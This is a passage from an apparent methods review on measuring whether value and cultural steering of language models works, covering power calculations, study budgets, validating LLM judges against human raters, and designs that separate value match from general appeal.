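India and Brazil differed by 14 points in Agarwal and colleagues' comparison with the untuned model, at 72 and 58 percent. If related judgments have correlations of 0.1, India's 310 judgments give about as much information as 116 independent ones, and the study could reliably detect only differences of about 17 points or more between the two countries. The observed difference would have a p-value of about 0.018, just above the 0.0167 that Holm's method requires for the smallest p-value among the three possible pairs of countries. The study therefore gives some reason to suspect that steering worked better in India than in Brazil,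 but the evidence is not strong enough to rely on.

The same calculation applies to groups within a country, such as traditional and untraditional raters, and a study needs the fewest judgments when the groups contribute equally. If only 20 percent of the judgments come from traditional raters, the study needs about 56 percent more judgments in total. Researchers can avoid this by giving people a values questionnaire first and then inviting back equal numbers from each group. Showing both groups the same response pairs also helps, because anything that makes a response attractive to both groups cancels out when their preferences are compared.

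### Estimating power by simulation

The formulas ignore ties, raters who drop out and uneven numbers of judgments. Card and colleagues recommend simulating the planned study many times and counting how often it finds the effect. Adapted to a preference study that uses a mixed-effects logistic model, the procedure is:

1. Choose the smallest preference share worth detecting, and the number of raters, prompts and judgments per rater.
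2. Choose how much raters and prompts vary. In the log-odds of the regression, a standard deviation of 0.8 for each corresponds to correlations of about 0.1.
3. Set the log-odds for a typical rater and prompt. With that much variation, an average share of 60 percent requires log-odds of about 0.49, compared with 0.41 if raters and prompts didn't vary.
4. Draw a random value for each rater and each prompt, and assign prompts to raters in the same way as in the real study.
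5. For each judgment, add the three values, convert the sum to a probability and draw a vote. If the real study will allow ties or lose some raters, include them here.
6. Fit the planned model to the simulated votes, and record whether it finds a significant preference for the steered response.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 at least 1,000 times. The proportion of significant results is the power.
8. Repeat the simulation with log-odds of zero. If much more than 5 percent of these results are significant in either direction, the analysis produces too many false positives.
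9. Repeat everything with larger and smaller variation, and choose a design that has enough power across the plausible range.

With 1,000 repetitions, an estimate of 80 percent is accurate to within about 2.5 percentage points. To compare two countries, researchers simulate both and record whether the difference between them is statistically significant.

Step 2 is the hardest because few papers report how much their raters varied. Card and colleagues had to estimate it from other people's datasets. A pilot helps only if it has enough raters and prompts, since ten of each will give a very rough estimate. Raters are also likely to differ more when they report their own values than when they judge what is typical of their country, so the rater correlation from one question may not apply to the other. Publishing the two standard deviations from the regression would make the next study easier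 to plan.

### Two ways to spend $1,000

Suppose that preparing a response pair costs $4, mostly for translation and for checking that neither answer names the country. Raters earn $12 an hour. Each needs ten minutes for the instructions and background questions, which costs $2, and two minutes per judgment, which costs 40 cents. A rater who judges ten pairs therefore costs $6. Ignoring platform fees, a team with $1,000 could choose either of these plans:

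| | Fewer prompts | More prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 40 ($160) | 100 ($400) |
| Raters, ten judgments each | 140 ($840) | 100 ($600) |
| Judgments | 1,400 | 1,000 |
| Effective judgments, both correlations 0.1 | 264 | 357 |
| Minimum detectable share | 58.6% | 57.4% |

The plan with more prompts collects 400 fewer judgments, but its effective sample size is larger by 93 independent judgments. If the prompts vary so little that the prompt correlation is below about 0.036, the plan with fewer prompts is better, because a judgment on a new prompt then adds little more than another judgment on an old one. When researchers don't know the correlation, using more prompts is safer because the result will also apply to a wider range of situations.

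The team can also choose how many pairs each rater judges. If c₀ is the fixed cost of a rater and c₁ the cost of a judgment, the best number for a given number of prompts is

m = √[(c₀/c₁) × (1 − ρ_r − ρ_p)/ρ_r]

With these costs and correlations, the best number of judgments per rater, m, is about six, but ten is nearly as good. For the plan with 100 prompts, five judgments per rater would give 366 effective judgments, ten would give 357, and 20 would give 300. If raters varied more, with a correlation of 0.3, the best number would fall to about three.

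*Beyond Top Activations* (2025) gives an example of planning by cost. Its human study tested written explanations of what individual neurons in a network respond to. Before collecting the main data, the researchers plotted expected error against cost for different numbers of raters per input. They chose 90 inputs with two raters each, which cost about $0.70 per explanation at $0.004 per judgment. Two raters per input were best for one method of combining the ratings, while one was about as good for the other.

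Testing partway through a study can save money, but only if researchers plan it in advance. If they test at the 5 percent level after half the judgments and again at the end, the chance of a false positive rises to about 8 percent. Using a 2.94 percent level for both tests keeps that chance at 5 percent. Wei and colleagues found that planned interim tests could achieve the same power with 18 percent fewer judgments, and were up to 27 percent more efficient with three times the budget. In the plan with 100 prompts, the team could recruit 50 raters, have them cover all the prompts, and recruit the other 50 only if the first result was unclear. Studies that stop early tend to overstate the preference, for the same reason that small studies do, so the team should report when it stopped.

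## When a language model can stand in for the raters

Human judgments are too expensive for many of the comparisons researchers want to make. Poole and Jahanbakhsh evaluated 20,064 responses for each method of personalising the model. At 40 cents each, one human judgment per response would have cost about $8,000 per method. Researchers therefore often have people rate a small sample of outputs, show that an LLM judge gives similar scores, and use the judge for the main results.

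To stand in for human raters, a language model should agree with them on individual responses, rank the steering methods in the same order, and be equally accurate for raters with different values. A model can pass one of these tests and fail another.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compares LLM judges with human raters on 300 responses from 25 models. The judges' and raters' scores for guardedness correlated at 0.60 on single responses and 0.78 on the models' averages. Averaging reduces random errors, so a judge that agrees only moderately with people on single responses can still rank models well. But a judge that gives an extra half point to any answer mentioning family could agree with people on most answers and still rank the wrong method first, because averaging doesn't remove errors that favour one method.

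A single agreement figure can also hide differences between value groups. If a judge matches 80 percent of untraditional raters' choices and 60 percent of traditional raters' choices, a study with equal numbers of both will report 70 percent agreement. That figure overstates the judge's accuracy for a model steered toward tradition.

Raw percent agreement can overstate how well a judge matches the raters. If people choose the steered response in 90 percent of pairs, a judge that always chooses it will agree with them 90 percent of the time, but its kappa, which corrects for chance, will be zero. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) recommends chance-corrected measures for this reason, and finds that LLM judges agree particularly weakly with one another about cultural sensitivity.

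### Poole and Jahanbakhsh's two human studies

Poole and Jahanbakhsh checked their value judge and their logic judge in separate studies. In the value study, 51 people each read ten answers to personal dilemmas, five from the unsteered model and five from a model prompted with the two values most relevant to the participant and the dilemma. For each answer, they rated how strongly it expressed six values, on a scale from 1 to 6. An LLM classifier had labeled three of these values relevant to the dilemma and three irrelevant. The study produced 510 evaluations and 3,060 ratings.

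| Values rated | Unsteered | Prompted | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target values | 4.44 | 4.62 | +0.19 | .031 |
| Other relevant values | 3.99 | 4.00 | +0.01 | .94 |
| Irrelevant values | 3.23 | 3.24 | 0.00 | .97 |

The changes come from unrounded averages. Raters noticed more of the target values in the prompted answers and no change in the other values, which is what successful steering should produce. But the increase they noticed was small, less than a fifth of a point on a six-point scale.

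The judge's scores correlated with people's at 0.48 overall, 0.44 on unsteered answers and 0.51 on prompted ones. This is moderate agreement, but a judge could achieve part of it just by recognising which values a dilemma raises, because people gave target values about 4.5 on average and irrelevant values about 3.2. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5, and each answer had two target values and one other relevant value, a judge that gave every value the average score for its type, without reading the answer, would reach a correlation of 0.39. A harder test would compare how much steering an answer changes the judge's score and people's scores for the same value.

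The value study left out activation steering and DPO, including the combination of DPO and prompting that did best on the automatic measures. Poole and Jahanbakhsh give two reasons. Prompting had the weakest effect of their three main methods, so they expect people and the judge to agree at least as much on the stronger ones. Prompting also avoids the style changes that fine-tuning can cause. Those changes might lead people and the judge to give similar scores without either responding to values.

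These are reasonable grounds for a first test of the judge, but they don't show whether the judge works on the fine-tuned answers behind the paper's best result. If fine-tuning changes the style of the answers in a way that misleads the judge, a study without fine-tuned answers can't detect the problem.

The logic study did include fine-tuned answers. Fifty-two people gave 549 ratings of 299 responses, using the same five-point rubric as the judge.

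| Method | People | LLM judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 4.10 | 3.97 | 0.13 |
| Prompting | 4.04 | 3.88 | 0.16 |
| DPO and prompting | 3.88 | 3.41 | 0.47 |

People and the judge ranked the three methods in the same order, but they disagreed about how much steering harmed the reasoning. People's average rating fell by 0.22 points from the unsteered model to DPO with prompting, while the judge's fell by 0.56. A developer who relied on the judge would overestimate the loss by a factor of about two and a half.

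Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that the judge partly penalised the values themselves, although its instructions told it to ignore an answer's stance. With prompting alone, it gave an average of 3.68 to answers steered toward personal values such as achievement and power, and 3.86 to answers steered toward social values such as caring. The answers steered toward personal values may also have been less well argued. If Poole and Jahanbakhsh are right, the judge is less accurate for users who care most about achievement, and a method that serves those users well will get an unfairly low score.

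### How much agreement to expect

In the logic study, agreement (weighted kappa) was 0.21 between the judge and a human rater and 0.10 between two human raters. This is weaker support for the judge than it may seem, because a good judge should agree with people more than they agree with each other. Suppose each person's rating is the sum of a quality that everyone perceives and an independent personal deviation. If two people's ratings correlate at r, a judge that measured only the shared quality would correlate with each of them at √r. For r = 0.10, this limit is 0.32. If we treat kappa as a correlation, the logic judge's 0.21 is about two thirds of the limit.

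*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) treats agreement among people as the practical limit on how well a language model judge can do on subjective rubrics. By this reasoning, that limit is too low. The paper's results also show that a judge's accuracy can vary widely between tasks. The judge's scores correlated with the average of three raters at 0.58 for image generation, 0.17 for outreach and 0.16 for making up acronyms.

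LLM judges seem to do best when they can compare a text with a written standard. For *The Culture Within* (2026), three annotators each decided whether 35 responses followed a documented cultural norm, and two LLM judges agreed with them at kappas of 0.72 and 0.73. When a judge found that a response followed the norm, the annotators agreed 96 percent of the time, so the judges mostly erred by rejecting responses that the annotators accepted.

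In *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* (2026), three people who were Singaporean or had lived in Singapore for at least five years judged a sample of 100 comparisons. The LLM judge's agreement with them was 0.63 on which response matched a value from the World Values Survey, but only 0.32 on which had the more authentic tone and reasoning for the person described. An LLM may therefore be a fair substitute for raters when they match responses to a written profile, but a poor one when they judge whether a response sounds like someone from their country.

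Agreement between LLMs is weaker evidence than agreement with people. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared five LLM judges with three people on real-world cultural questions. On answer quality, agreement between LLMs and people was 88 percent as high as agreement among the people, but on two subjective rubrics it was only 58 and 66 percent as high. The LLMs can agree with one another and still miss things that people notice. Checking one LLM judge against another can catch careless scoring, but not a stereotype that both models share.

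### Accuracy for different groups

In *CuBEs*, Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji (2026) tested whether judges apply the standards of different cultures. They studied risky model behaviour, such as political bias, stereotyping and reinforcing a user's delusions, rather than steering. They recruited 60 annotators, five from each of 12 cultures, and gave each annotator 31 short scenes set in their own culture. The scenes covered 11 questions on which reasonable people might differ, such as whether helping with a practical task validates the belief behind it.

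In one scene from the Philippines, a user believes in *usog*, a folk explanation for illness. The model rejects this explanation and names medical causes, but agrees to help keep a log that includes a visit to a folk healer. Annotators judged whether the model had reinforced a delusion fully, partially or not at all.

Only one of the 11 questions received the same majority answer in all 12 cultures, and four received completely opposite answers. Annotators from Pakistan, the Philippines and Nigeria, for example, were stricter than the others about responses that invoked a stereotype. Of the four judges tested, Claude Opus 4.5 agreed most closely with the majority labels, with a weighted kappa of 0.633. Ayad and colleagues chose Gemini 3 Flash, which scored 0.631 and was much cheaper.

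The judges agreed with people most in cultures where the annotators agreed with each other. Agreement between annotators was 0.54 in Nigeria and 0.52 in Egypt, but only 0.13 in India and 0.10 in France. Ayad and colleagues suggest that disagreement within a culture may explain some of the judges' apparent errors there.

A rough calculation supports this. If two annotators' ratings correlate at r, the reliability of the average of k annotators is

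r_k = k · r / (1 + (k − 1) · r)

A perfect judge would correlate with that average at √r_k. With five annotators, that correlation is 0.93 for Nigeria and 0.60 for France, if we treat the kappas as correlations and the majority label as an average. A judge that was equally good in both countries would therefore look much worse in France. But a judge that really was worse in France would be hard to detect, because five annotators give such an unreliable standard there. France would need about 52 annotators per scene to match Nigeria's reliability with five.

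Despite the high overall agreement, the judges also made a consistent error. According to Ayad and colleagues, they changed their labels between cultures less than people did, and tended toward the answer most cultures gave. Such a judge would make models steered toward different countries look more alike than they do to people from those countries.

Telling the judge which demographic group to represent may not bring its ratings closer to that group's. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, had 23 open-weight models rate how offensive, polite or intimate texts were, then compared their ratings with those of different groups of annotators. Without demographic information, the models best matched White and college-educated annotators. When the prompt named a group, the ratings moved closer to those of majority groups and further from those of minority groups,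 most strongly for offensiveness. Larger models had the same problem.

Researchers can test value groups in a similar way by giving raters a values questionnaire. They can measure how well the judge agrees with the most and least traditional raters, and compare each figure with how well people in that group agree with each other. Poole and Jahanbakhsh already had responses to the 57-item PVQ from participants in both of their studies, so this comparison would need no new recruitment, although with about 50 people it would detect only a large difference.

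### Judging from a full value profile

Researchers could also give the judge the rater's measured values instead of a demographic label. Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested in *EVALUESTEER* whether models can use such information to predict which of two responses a person would prefer. They built 288 user profiles by pairing 18 sets of World Values Survey answers with 16 sets of style preferences. A full profile contained about 200 statements on values and four on style. GPT-4o wrote the pairs of responses, which differed in values, style or both.

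Even the best of six models chose the matching response less than 75 percent of the time when given the full profile of 200 statements. Accuracy was above 99 percent when the profile contained only the statements relevant to the prompt. The models could recognise a value in a response but often failed to find the relevant preference in the full profile.

The 99 percent figure partly reflects how Ghate and colleagues built the test. They kept only conversations on which GPT-4.1 chose correctly every time when given the relevant preferences, which removed the pairs where values were hard to recognise. The "correct" response was also the one written to match the profile, and nobody with that profile confirmed the choice. The figures are therefore an optimistic estimate of how well these models would predict real people's votes. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may find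 relevant preferences more reliably.

The models' errors favored some values and styles over others. Without a profile, the models preferred secular responses, and most preferred longer ones. When one response matched the user's values and the other matched the user's preferred style, and the prompt gave neither priority, the models chose the style match more often by about 33 percentage points. In a steering study, such a judge could reward a change in tone over a change in values, a mistake that researchers also try to prevent in human raters.

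A judge should therefore see a short list of relevant values rather than a whole profile. If another LLM chooses those values, its mistakes affect the judge's results.

### When the same judge steers and scores

Poole and Jahanbakhsh used LLM judgments at nearly every stage. LLMs labelled the values in the training examples, and a classifier chose which values to steer toward. The same classifier also decided which values counted in the final score. To choose the strength and location of activation steering, the researchers tried different settings on 132 dilemmas and kept the one with the best score:

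score = 0.5 × logical quality + 0.5 × gain in value alignment

The logic judge supplied the first term and the value judge the second, and both judges also scored the final results. The researchers used different dilemmas for the final test, which prevents the settings from fitting the dilemmas used for tuning. But the settings could still fit the judges' errors, because the judges will make the same errors on new dilemmas.

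Suppose ten settings are equally good, but the judge's score for each has a lasting error with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On average, the highest-scoring setting will look about 0.15 points better than it is, and it will look just as good when the same judge scores new answers. Ratings from people would reveal the overestimate.

Using a judge from a different company than the model being judged removes only some of the possible bias. Poole and Jahanbakhsh repeated their prompting experiments with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to see whether their results held beyond small open-source models. The average correlation with users' profiles still rose, from 0.06 without steering to 0.35 with prompts naming the relevant values. Because the judges were OpenAI models, a bias toward text from their own model family is unlikely to explain the rise. But the judges and Gemini may still associate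 a value with the same wrong kind of language.

PLURAL's evaluation is similarly circular. Agarwal and colleagues used GPT-5 Mini as one of three models to write the training data, and also as the judge that scored the tuned models' answers. Their human study partly avoided this problem because people cast the votes. But they had used the judge's scores to select the 36 prompts that people saw, so raters had little chance to find differences that those scores had missed.

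If researchers validate a model judge only on responses it scored very high or very low, its agreement with human raters will look better than it would on ordinary responses. Validating on a random sample of responses avoids this. Researchers should also reserve one set of human judgments for the final comparison, and not use it for any tuning or selection.

### Correcting the judge with human judgments

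Researchers don't have to choose between a large automated study and a small human one. Prediction-powered inference uses a random sample of human judgments to measure the judge's average error, then subtracts that error from the judge's result on the full set. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the estimate as

θ̂ = p̂ − (1/m) Σⱼ (Ŷⱼ − Yⱼ)

Here p̂ is the judge's preference share on the large set, and m is the number of pairs that people also judged. For each of those pairs, Ŷⱼ is 1 if the judge chose the steered response, and Yⱼ is 1 if the person did. Each is 0 otherwise.

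Suppose a language model judge compares 2,000 response pairs and chooses the steered response in 1,400 of them, or 70 percent. People and the judge both assess another 200 pairs, drawn at random from the same pool. People choose the steered response in 120 (60 percent) and the judge in 142 (71 percent). The judge's share is 11 points too high on these pairs, so the corrected share is 70 − 11 = 59 percent, which is an unbiased estimate of how often people would choose the steered response across the pool.

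Whether it is also more precise than the human votes alone depends on how often the judge and people disagree. The variance is

p̂(1 − p̂)/n + (d − b²)/m

where n is the number of pairs in the large set, d is the proportion of shared pairs on which they disagree and b is the judge's average error, here 0.11. If they disagree on 28 of the 200 pairs, the standard error is 2.7 points, compared with 3.5 for the human votes alone. If they disagree on 50, it is 3.6, so adding the judge makes the estimate slightly worse.

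A refinement called PPI++ reduces the judge's influence when it is a poor guide. For a preference share, it can be written as

θ̂ = Ȳ + λ(p̂ − Ȳ_judge)

where Ȳ is the human share on the 200 pairs and Ȳ_judge is the judge's share on the same pairs. Setting λ to 1 gives the original estimate, and setting it to 0 leaves only the human votes. The data determine the best value, which here is 0.70 when the judge and people disagree on 28 pairs and 0.46 when they disagree on 50.

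| Method | Disagreements | Estimate | 95% interval | Equivalent human judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | – | 60.0% | 53–67% | 200 |
| Original correction | 28 of 200 | 59.0% | 54–64% | 322 |
| Original correction | 50 of 200 | 59.0% | 52–66% | 185 |
| PPI++ | 28 of 200 | 59.3% | 54–64% | 374 |
| PPI++ | 50 of 200 | 59.5% | 53–66% | 250 |

The better judge in this example has a kappa of about 0.69, close to the figures for documented norms in *The Culture Within*, and adds the equivalent of 174 human judgments. The weaker one has a kappa of 0.45 and adds the equivalent of 50. Either gain may be worthwhile because the judge costs little to run, but in both cases 2,000 automated comparisons are far less informative than 2,000 human ones.

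The judge's scores need a separate correction for each steering method. In Poole and Jahanbakhsh's main evaluation, the logic judge gave the unsteered model an average of 3.995 and DPO with prompting 3.41, a fall of 0.59 points. Adding the average difference between people's scores and the judge's, 0.26, to both would leave the fall unchanged. Adding each method's own difference, 0.13 for the unsteered model and 0.47 for DPO with prompting, reduces it to about 0.25. This figure is approximate because the dilemmas in the human study were chosen partly to suit the participants' values. Value groups need separate corrections for the same reason that methods do, so a study of three methods and two groups has to estimate six corrections.

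The sample that people judge must also represent the full set. If people assess only the pairs that the model judge rated as most different, the correction may be wrong for the rest. Most versions of the method assume that researchers choose the pairs without looking at earlier votes, although *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends it to studies in which researchers choose pairs as votes come in. The intervals above treat the judgments as independent, so a real study would need wider intervals to account for raters and prompts that appear more than once.

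## What a preference result shows about the steering method

Suppose raters who value tradition prefer responses steered toward tradition to baseline responses 70 percent of the time, in a study large enough to rule out chance. This result would not establish that steering gave the responses the intended values. The steered responses may be better written, or they may appeal to raters regardless of their values. Steering may also have changed other values that these raters care about, or the raters may be recognising a stereotype of their group. Even if they did recognise their own values, a one-sentence prompt might have worked as well as steering.

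| Rival explanation | Control | Result that counts against the method |
|---|---|---|
| The steered responses are better written | Match length and format, and ask separately which response is clearer | The preference disappears when raters find both responses equally clear |
| Anyone would prefer them | Have a group with different values judge the same pairs | Both groups choose the steered response equally often |
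| Steering moved other values | Ask about those values too | They rise as much as the target value |
| The responses play to a stereotype | Vary the steering strength and compare the responses with survey data | Raters still prefer responses that go well past the group's measured position |
| A simple prompt would do as well | Use a prompt naming the target as the baseline | Raters choose the prompted responses at least as often |

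Researchers control for writing quality and the baseline when they prepare the response pairs. The other controls depend on who rates the pairs, which questions they answer and how strongly the researchers steer the model.

### Two value groups judging the same outputs

A crossover design tests whether the steered responses also appeal to people outside the target group. Researchers steer one response toward group A's profile and another toward group B's, and both groups compare the two. If people choose by their values, each group will favour the response steered toward its own profile.

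Suppose group A chooses the A-steered response 70 percent of the time and group B chooses it 60 percent of the time. Let g be the advantage, in percentage points, that this response has with everyone. Let m be what it gains with A, and loses with B, because of its values:

A's share = 50 + g + m = 70

B's share = 50 + g − m = 60

Solving the equations gives g = 15 and m = 5, so general liking accounts for 15 points of group A's preference and value match for 5. A study of group A alone would report 70 percent, and readers would probably attribute all 20 points above 50 percent to value match.

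| A's share for the A-steered response | B's share for it | General liking (g) | Value match (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 0 | 20 |
| 70% | 60% | 15 | 5 |
| 70% | 70% | 20 | 0 |
| 70% | 80% | 25 | −5 |
| 55% | 25% | −10 | 15 |

In a study of group A alone, the first four rows would look the same. In the last row, the result would be only 55 percent, although the value match is three times as large as in the 70/60 case. The A-steered responses in that row are less appealing in general, perhaps because steering made them clumsy, and this offsets most of the effect of the match.

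The equations assume that value match is equally strong in both groups. If it isn't, the ten-point gap between 70 and 60 percent is the sum of the two groups' value-match effects, for example eight points in A and two in B. Researchers can separate these effects by also having each group compare each steered response with an unsteered one. The gap still measures how much the groups' choices differ. Detecting a gap of this size takes about 356 independent judgments per group.

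The crossover removes only the effect of qualities that both groups like equally. Suppose the responses steered toward tradition are also more formal, and traditional people prefer formal writing. The groups will then choose differently even if neither notices a difference in the responses' values, so researchers still have to match the responses for style.

Both groups should read the same text in the same language. Their profiles should differ clearly, because steering toward similar profiles gives similar responses, and raters will have little reason to prefer one over the other.

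When the steering targets are countries, Indian and Japanese raters could each compare an India-steered response with a Japan-steered one and say which is more typical of their own country. This would show whether people can tell the two apart, but not whether either response is accurate, because raters could just as easily tell caricatures of the two countries apart.

### Asking half the raters for the opposite value

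If every question asks which response expresses more tradition, a rater who has learned to spot steered text by its odd phrasing will give the steering method a perfect score by always picking the steered response.

Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, prevented this by randomising the question. They studied models that produce both text and images, and tested whether a steering vector computed from one also works on the other. Their eight concepts each had two poles, such as happy and sad or clean and dirty. Human reviewers compared 320 pairs of outputs, each with one steered and one unsteered, without knowing which was which. Each pair received three reviews. About half the time the question named the pole the researchers had steered toward, and otherwise it named the opposite. Reviewers could also declare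 a tie.

When the question names the opposite pole, the correct answer is the unsteered output, so someone who always picks the steered output is right only about half the time.

A small model shows how this separates recognition from habit. In a proportion a of judgments, the rater sees the difference in values and answers by it. In the rest, the rater picks the steered response with probability q, whichever pole the question names. The steered response then gets these shares:

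Asked for the target value: a + (1 − a)q

Asked for the opposite value: (1 − a)q

The difference between the two shares is a. If a is 0.2 and q is 0.7, raters pick the steered response 76 percent of the time when asked for tradition and 56 percent when asked for independence, so recognition accounts for 20 points. If raters saw no difference in values and picked the steered response 76 percent of the time out of habit, both shares would be 76 percent.

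Zeng and colleagues used the reviews to validate an LLM judge, which agreed with the majority of reviewers at a kappa of 0.62. None of their concepts was a value, but researchers could easily use the same method for values by asking half the raters which response gives more weight to family duty and the other half which gives more weight to personal independence.

Reversing the question to ask which response fits a rater's values worse does not remove the effect of general liking. A rater who finds the steered response warmer may say that it fits her values better and then name the other response as the worse fit, just as she would if she were judging values. Testing for general liking requires a second value group.

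### Whether other values moved

A method that makes every answer more opinionated will raise the target value along with everything else. Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026), in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, measured this by asking about several values for each pair. They steered a small Llama model's answers to 200 questions about climate toward one of four values: scientific accuracy, economic and technological solutions, social justice, or duties to future generations. An LLM judge then compared each steered answer with the unsteered one and decided which put more emphasis on a named value. It did this for the target and for the other three values. The net effect is

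P(steered answer chosen on the target value) − average P(steered answer chosen on the other values)

Ties count as half. A method that raises all four values equally scores zero, however strong it is.

The other values move because the steering vectors overlap. For two vectors of length one, the overlap is their cosine, which is 0 for unrelated directions and 1 for identical ones. If the vectors for social justice and future generations have a cosine of 0.7, adding one unit of the social justice vector also moves the activations 0.7 units along the future generations vector. Pan and colleagues correct for this by subtracting some of the second vector. Here they would add 1.96 units of the social justice vector and subtract 1.37 units of the future generations vector, which moves the activations 1 unit along social justice and leaves them unchanged along future generations.

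| Method | Chosen on the target value | Chosen on the other values | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected steering | 55.2% | 49.4% | 5.9 points |
| Corrected steering | 56.8% | 42.9% | 14.0 points |

The two methods look almost the same on the target value alone. Nearly all the improvement comes from the other values, which the corrected answers emphasise less than the unsteered answers do.

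Whether that is an improvement depends on the target value profile. A user who wants more attention to social justice may not want less scientific accuracy, but a method can raise its net effect by reducing scientific accuracy. When Pan and colleagues steered toward future generations with the correction, the judge chose the steered answer 48.8 percent of the time on that value and 46.0 percent on the others. The net effect is positive even though the steered answers put no more emphasis on the target than the unsteered ones. Papers should therefore report both rates as well as the difference.

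Pan and colleagues also had five annotators judge 240 of the comparisons without knowing which answers were steered. They excluded one annotator because that person's judgments bore almost no relation to anyone else's. Their published rates fit the following counts.

| How often people chose the steered answer | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| On the target value | 7 of 47 (15%) | 16 of 49 (33%) |
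| On another value | 9 of 78 (12%) | 9 of 66 (14%) |

The paper overstates the evidence when it concludes that human evaluation "confirms" that the correction behaves as claimed. In the LLM judge's scores, the correction works mainly by reducing emphasis on the other values, but people chose the corrected answers slightly more often on those values. The net effects in the human data are 3 points and 19 points, and a simple test of the difference between them gives a p-value of about 0.12. People also chose the steered answer in at most a third of target comparisons. The rest combine ties with wins for the unsteered answer, so the steered answers may have lost more often than they won.

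A preference study can measure off-target values without becoming much longer if researchers ask about only one value per pair, choosing the target half the time and another value otherwise. In a study of Schwartz's values, the most useful additions are a neighbour of the target on the circle, the value opposite it, and one that the steering should not affect, like the irrelevant values in Poole and Jahanbakhsh's study.

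Some movement in other values is desirable. A profile that ranks tradition highly will often rank conformity highly too, and steering toward it should raise both. The correction can then weaken the intended effect. When Pan and colleagues asked for equal emphasis on two values whose vectors had a cosine of 0.87, uncorrected steering had a net effect of 15.5 points and corrected steering only 3.5. Closely related values are common in real profiles, so a method that does better when tested on one value at a time may do worse on a whole profile.

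### Varying the steering strength

Most studies test one steering strength. Testing several gives a dose-response curve, which shows how the preference share changes as the steering gets stronger. In activation steering, researchers can also reverse a vector that makes a model more traditional, so that the model becomes less traditional than it is without steering.

Suppose traditional raters compare steered responses with unsteered ones at four strengths. Different causes would produce different curves:

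| What raters respond to | Strength −2 | Strength −1 | Strength +1 | Strength +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The value | 30% | 40% | 60% | 70% |
| Damage to the writing | 35% | 45% | 45% | 35% |
| An appealing side effect of any steering | 65% | 55% | 55% | 65% |

A study that tested only strength +1 could not distinguish the result in the first row from a slightly stronger side effect. Testing both directions lets researchers separate the effect of the value from the side effects, much as they do in a crossover. If the share is 60 percent at +2 and 25 percent at −2, half the difference, 17.5 points, is due to the value. The average is 42.5 percent, so steering at this strength also lowers the share by 7.5 points from 50 percent for other reasons. This assumes that the side effects are equally strong in both directions, so researchers should compare fluency and length at each strength.

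Zeng and colleagues used LLM judges to test five steering strengths in each direction. For text, the judge recognised the concept most often at about 40 percent of the maximum strength. At that strength, fluency had already fallen to about three quarters of its unsteered level, and it collapsed at higher strengths. They told the judge to ignore broken writing. Raters in a preference study get no such instruction, so their preference would probably peak at a lower strength.

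Stronger steering is also not always better, because the target is a position on a scale. In the earlier example, the country averages 4.5 on a seven-point scale from individual to group priorities, and the unsteered response scored 3.8. Raters who judged by closeness to the average would like a steered response best at 4.5. They should split evenly at 5.2, where both responses are 0.7 points from the average, and prefer the unsteered response above that. If raters still prefer the steered response at 6 and 6.8, they are favoring any response on the expected side, however extreme, and the high preference share is not evidence that the response represents the country.

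This makes the curve one of the few tests that can catch a stereotype shared by the model and its raters. It needs a reliable way to link response scores to the survey scale, usually an LLM judge or trained readers. Khanuja and colleagues warn that over-steering could produce caricatures. For each country, they chose the lowest of four steering strengths that beat a country prompt on an LLM-judged cultural score and kept the text fluent. This gives a reasonable working setting but doesn't show where people from the country would start to object.

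Researchers can run a dose-response study without multiplying the number of judgments by showing each rater one strength per prompt, chosen at random, and testing for a trend across all the votes. Prompting and fine-tuning have no simple strength setting, but researchers can compare a mildly worded instruction with a forceful one, or a model from early in fine-tuning with the final one.

### A win without a distinct country profile

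In the human study by Agarwal and colleagues, no rater compared models tuned for different countries, so Indian raters' preference for an India-tuned model doesn't establish that the model has learned something specific to India. The paper also measures how similar the different countries' models were.

Averaged over the nine dimensions and all pairs of the five countries, the countries' own GLOBE scores differed by 0.494 points. The LLM judge's scores for the five tuned models differed by 0.089 points on the same measure. The models therefore kept about 18 percent of the variation between the countries.

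The average distance between the tuned models, 0.089, is small compared with how far tuning moved them. India's error fell from 1.304 to 0.943, so the India-tuned model's scores must have moved by at least 0.361 points on average. If its distance from the other tuned models was close to the average, replacing it with the Japan-tuned model would have increased India's error by at most about 0.09, leaving at least three quarters of the improvement.

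The remaining error for India was also nearly twice the average gap between two real countries, so an accurate imitation of some other country might have come closer to India by this measure.

Tuning thus seems to have changed the models in mostly the same way for every country. The tuned models may have become less individualistic, or more willing to take sides, which suited all the countries better than the original Llama did. This would fit the strong preferences in both India and Japan, but the preference shares can't show whether this happened or the models learned two separate profiles.

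Agarwal and colleagues attribute the compression to the training method. The survey-based training data clearly differed between countries, and a model trained to imitate the preferred answers, without contrasting them with dispreferred ones, kept more of that variation, 23 percent after one pass through the data and 30 percent after two. They also report that each model moved in the right direction for its country, but not far enough. However, more variation is not always more accurate, because models can differ in ways that the countries don't.

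The 18 percent figure may be too low because it depends on an LLM judge, and Ayad and colleagues found that such judges vary their standards between cultures less than people do. Averaging over 100 prompts per dimension can also hide differences on individual prompts that a rater would notice.

A crossover, in which Indian and Japanese raters both compare the India-tuned model with the Japan-tuned one, would settle the question more directly. The value match m would then measure how well the two groups could tell the models apart. An easier alternative is to compare the India-tuned model with a baseline trained on all the countries' data combined. If Indian raters liked the baseline as much, a developer would have no reason to train a separate model for India.

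### When an instruction does as well

Pan and colleagues compared corrected steering with prompting, in which they told the unsteered model to "emphasize" the target value and changed nothing else. By the LLM judge's scores, prompting had a net effect of 16.9 points and corrected steering had 14.0, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.23).

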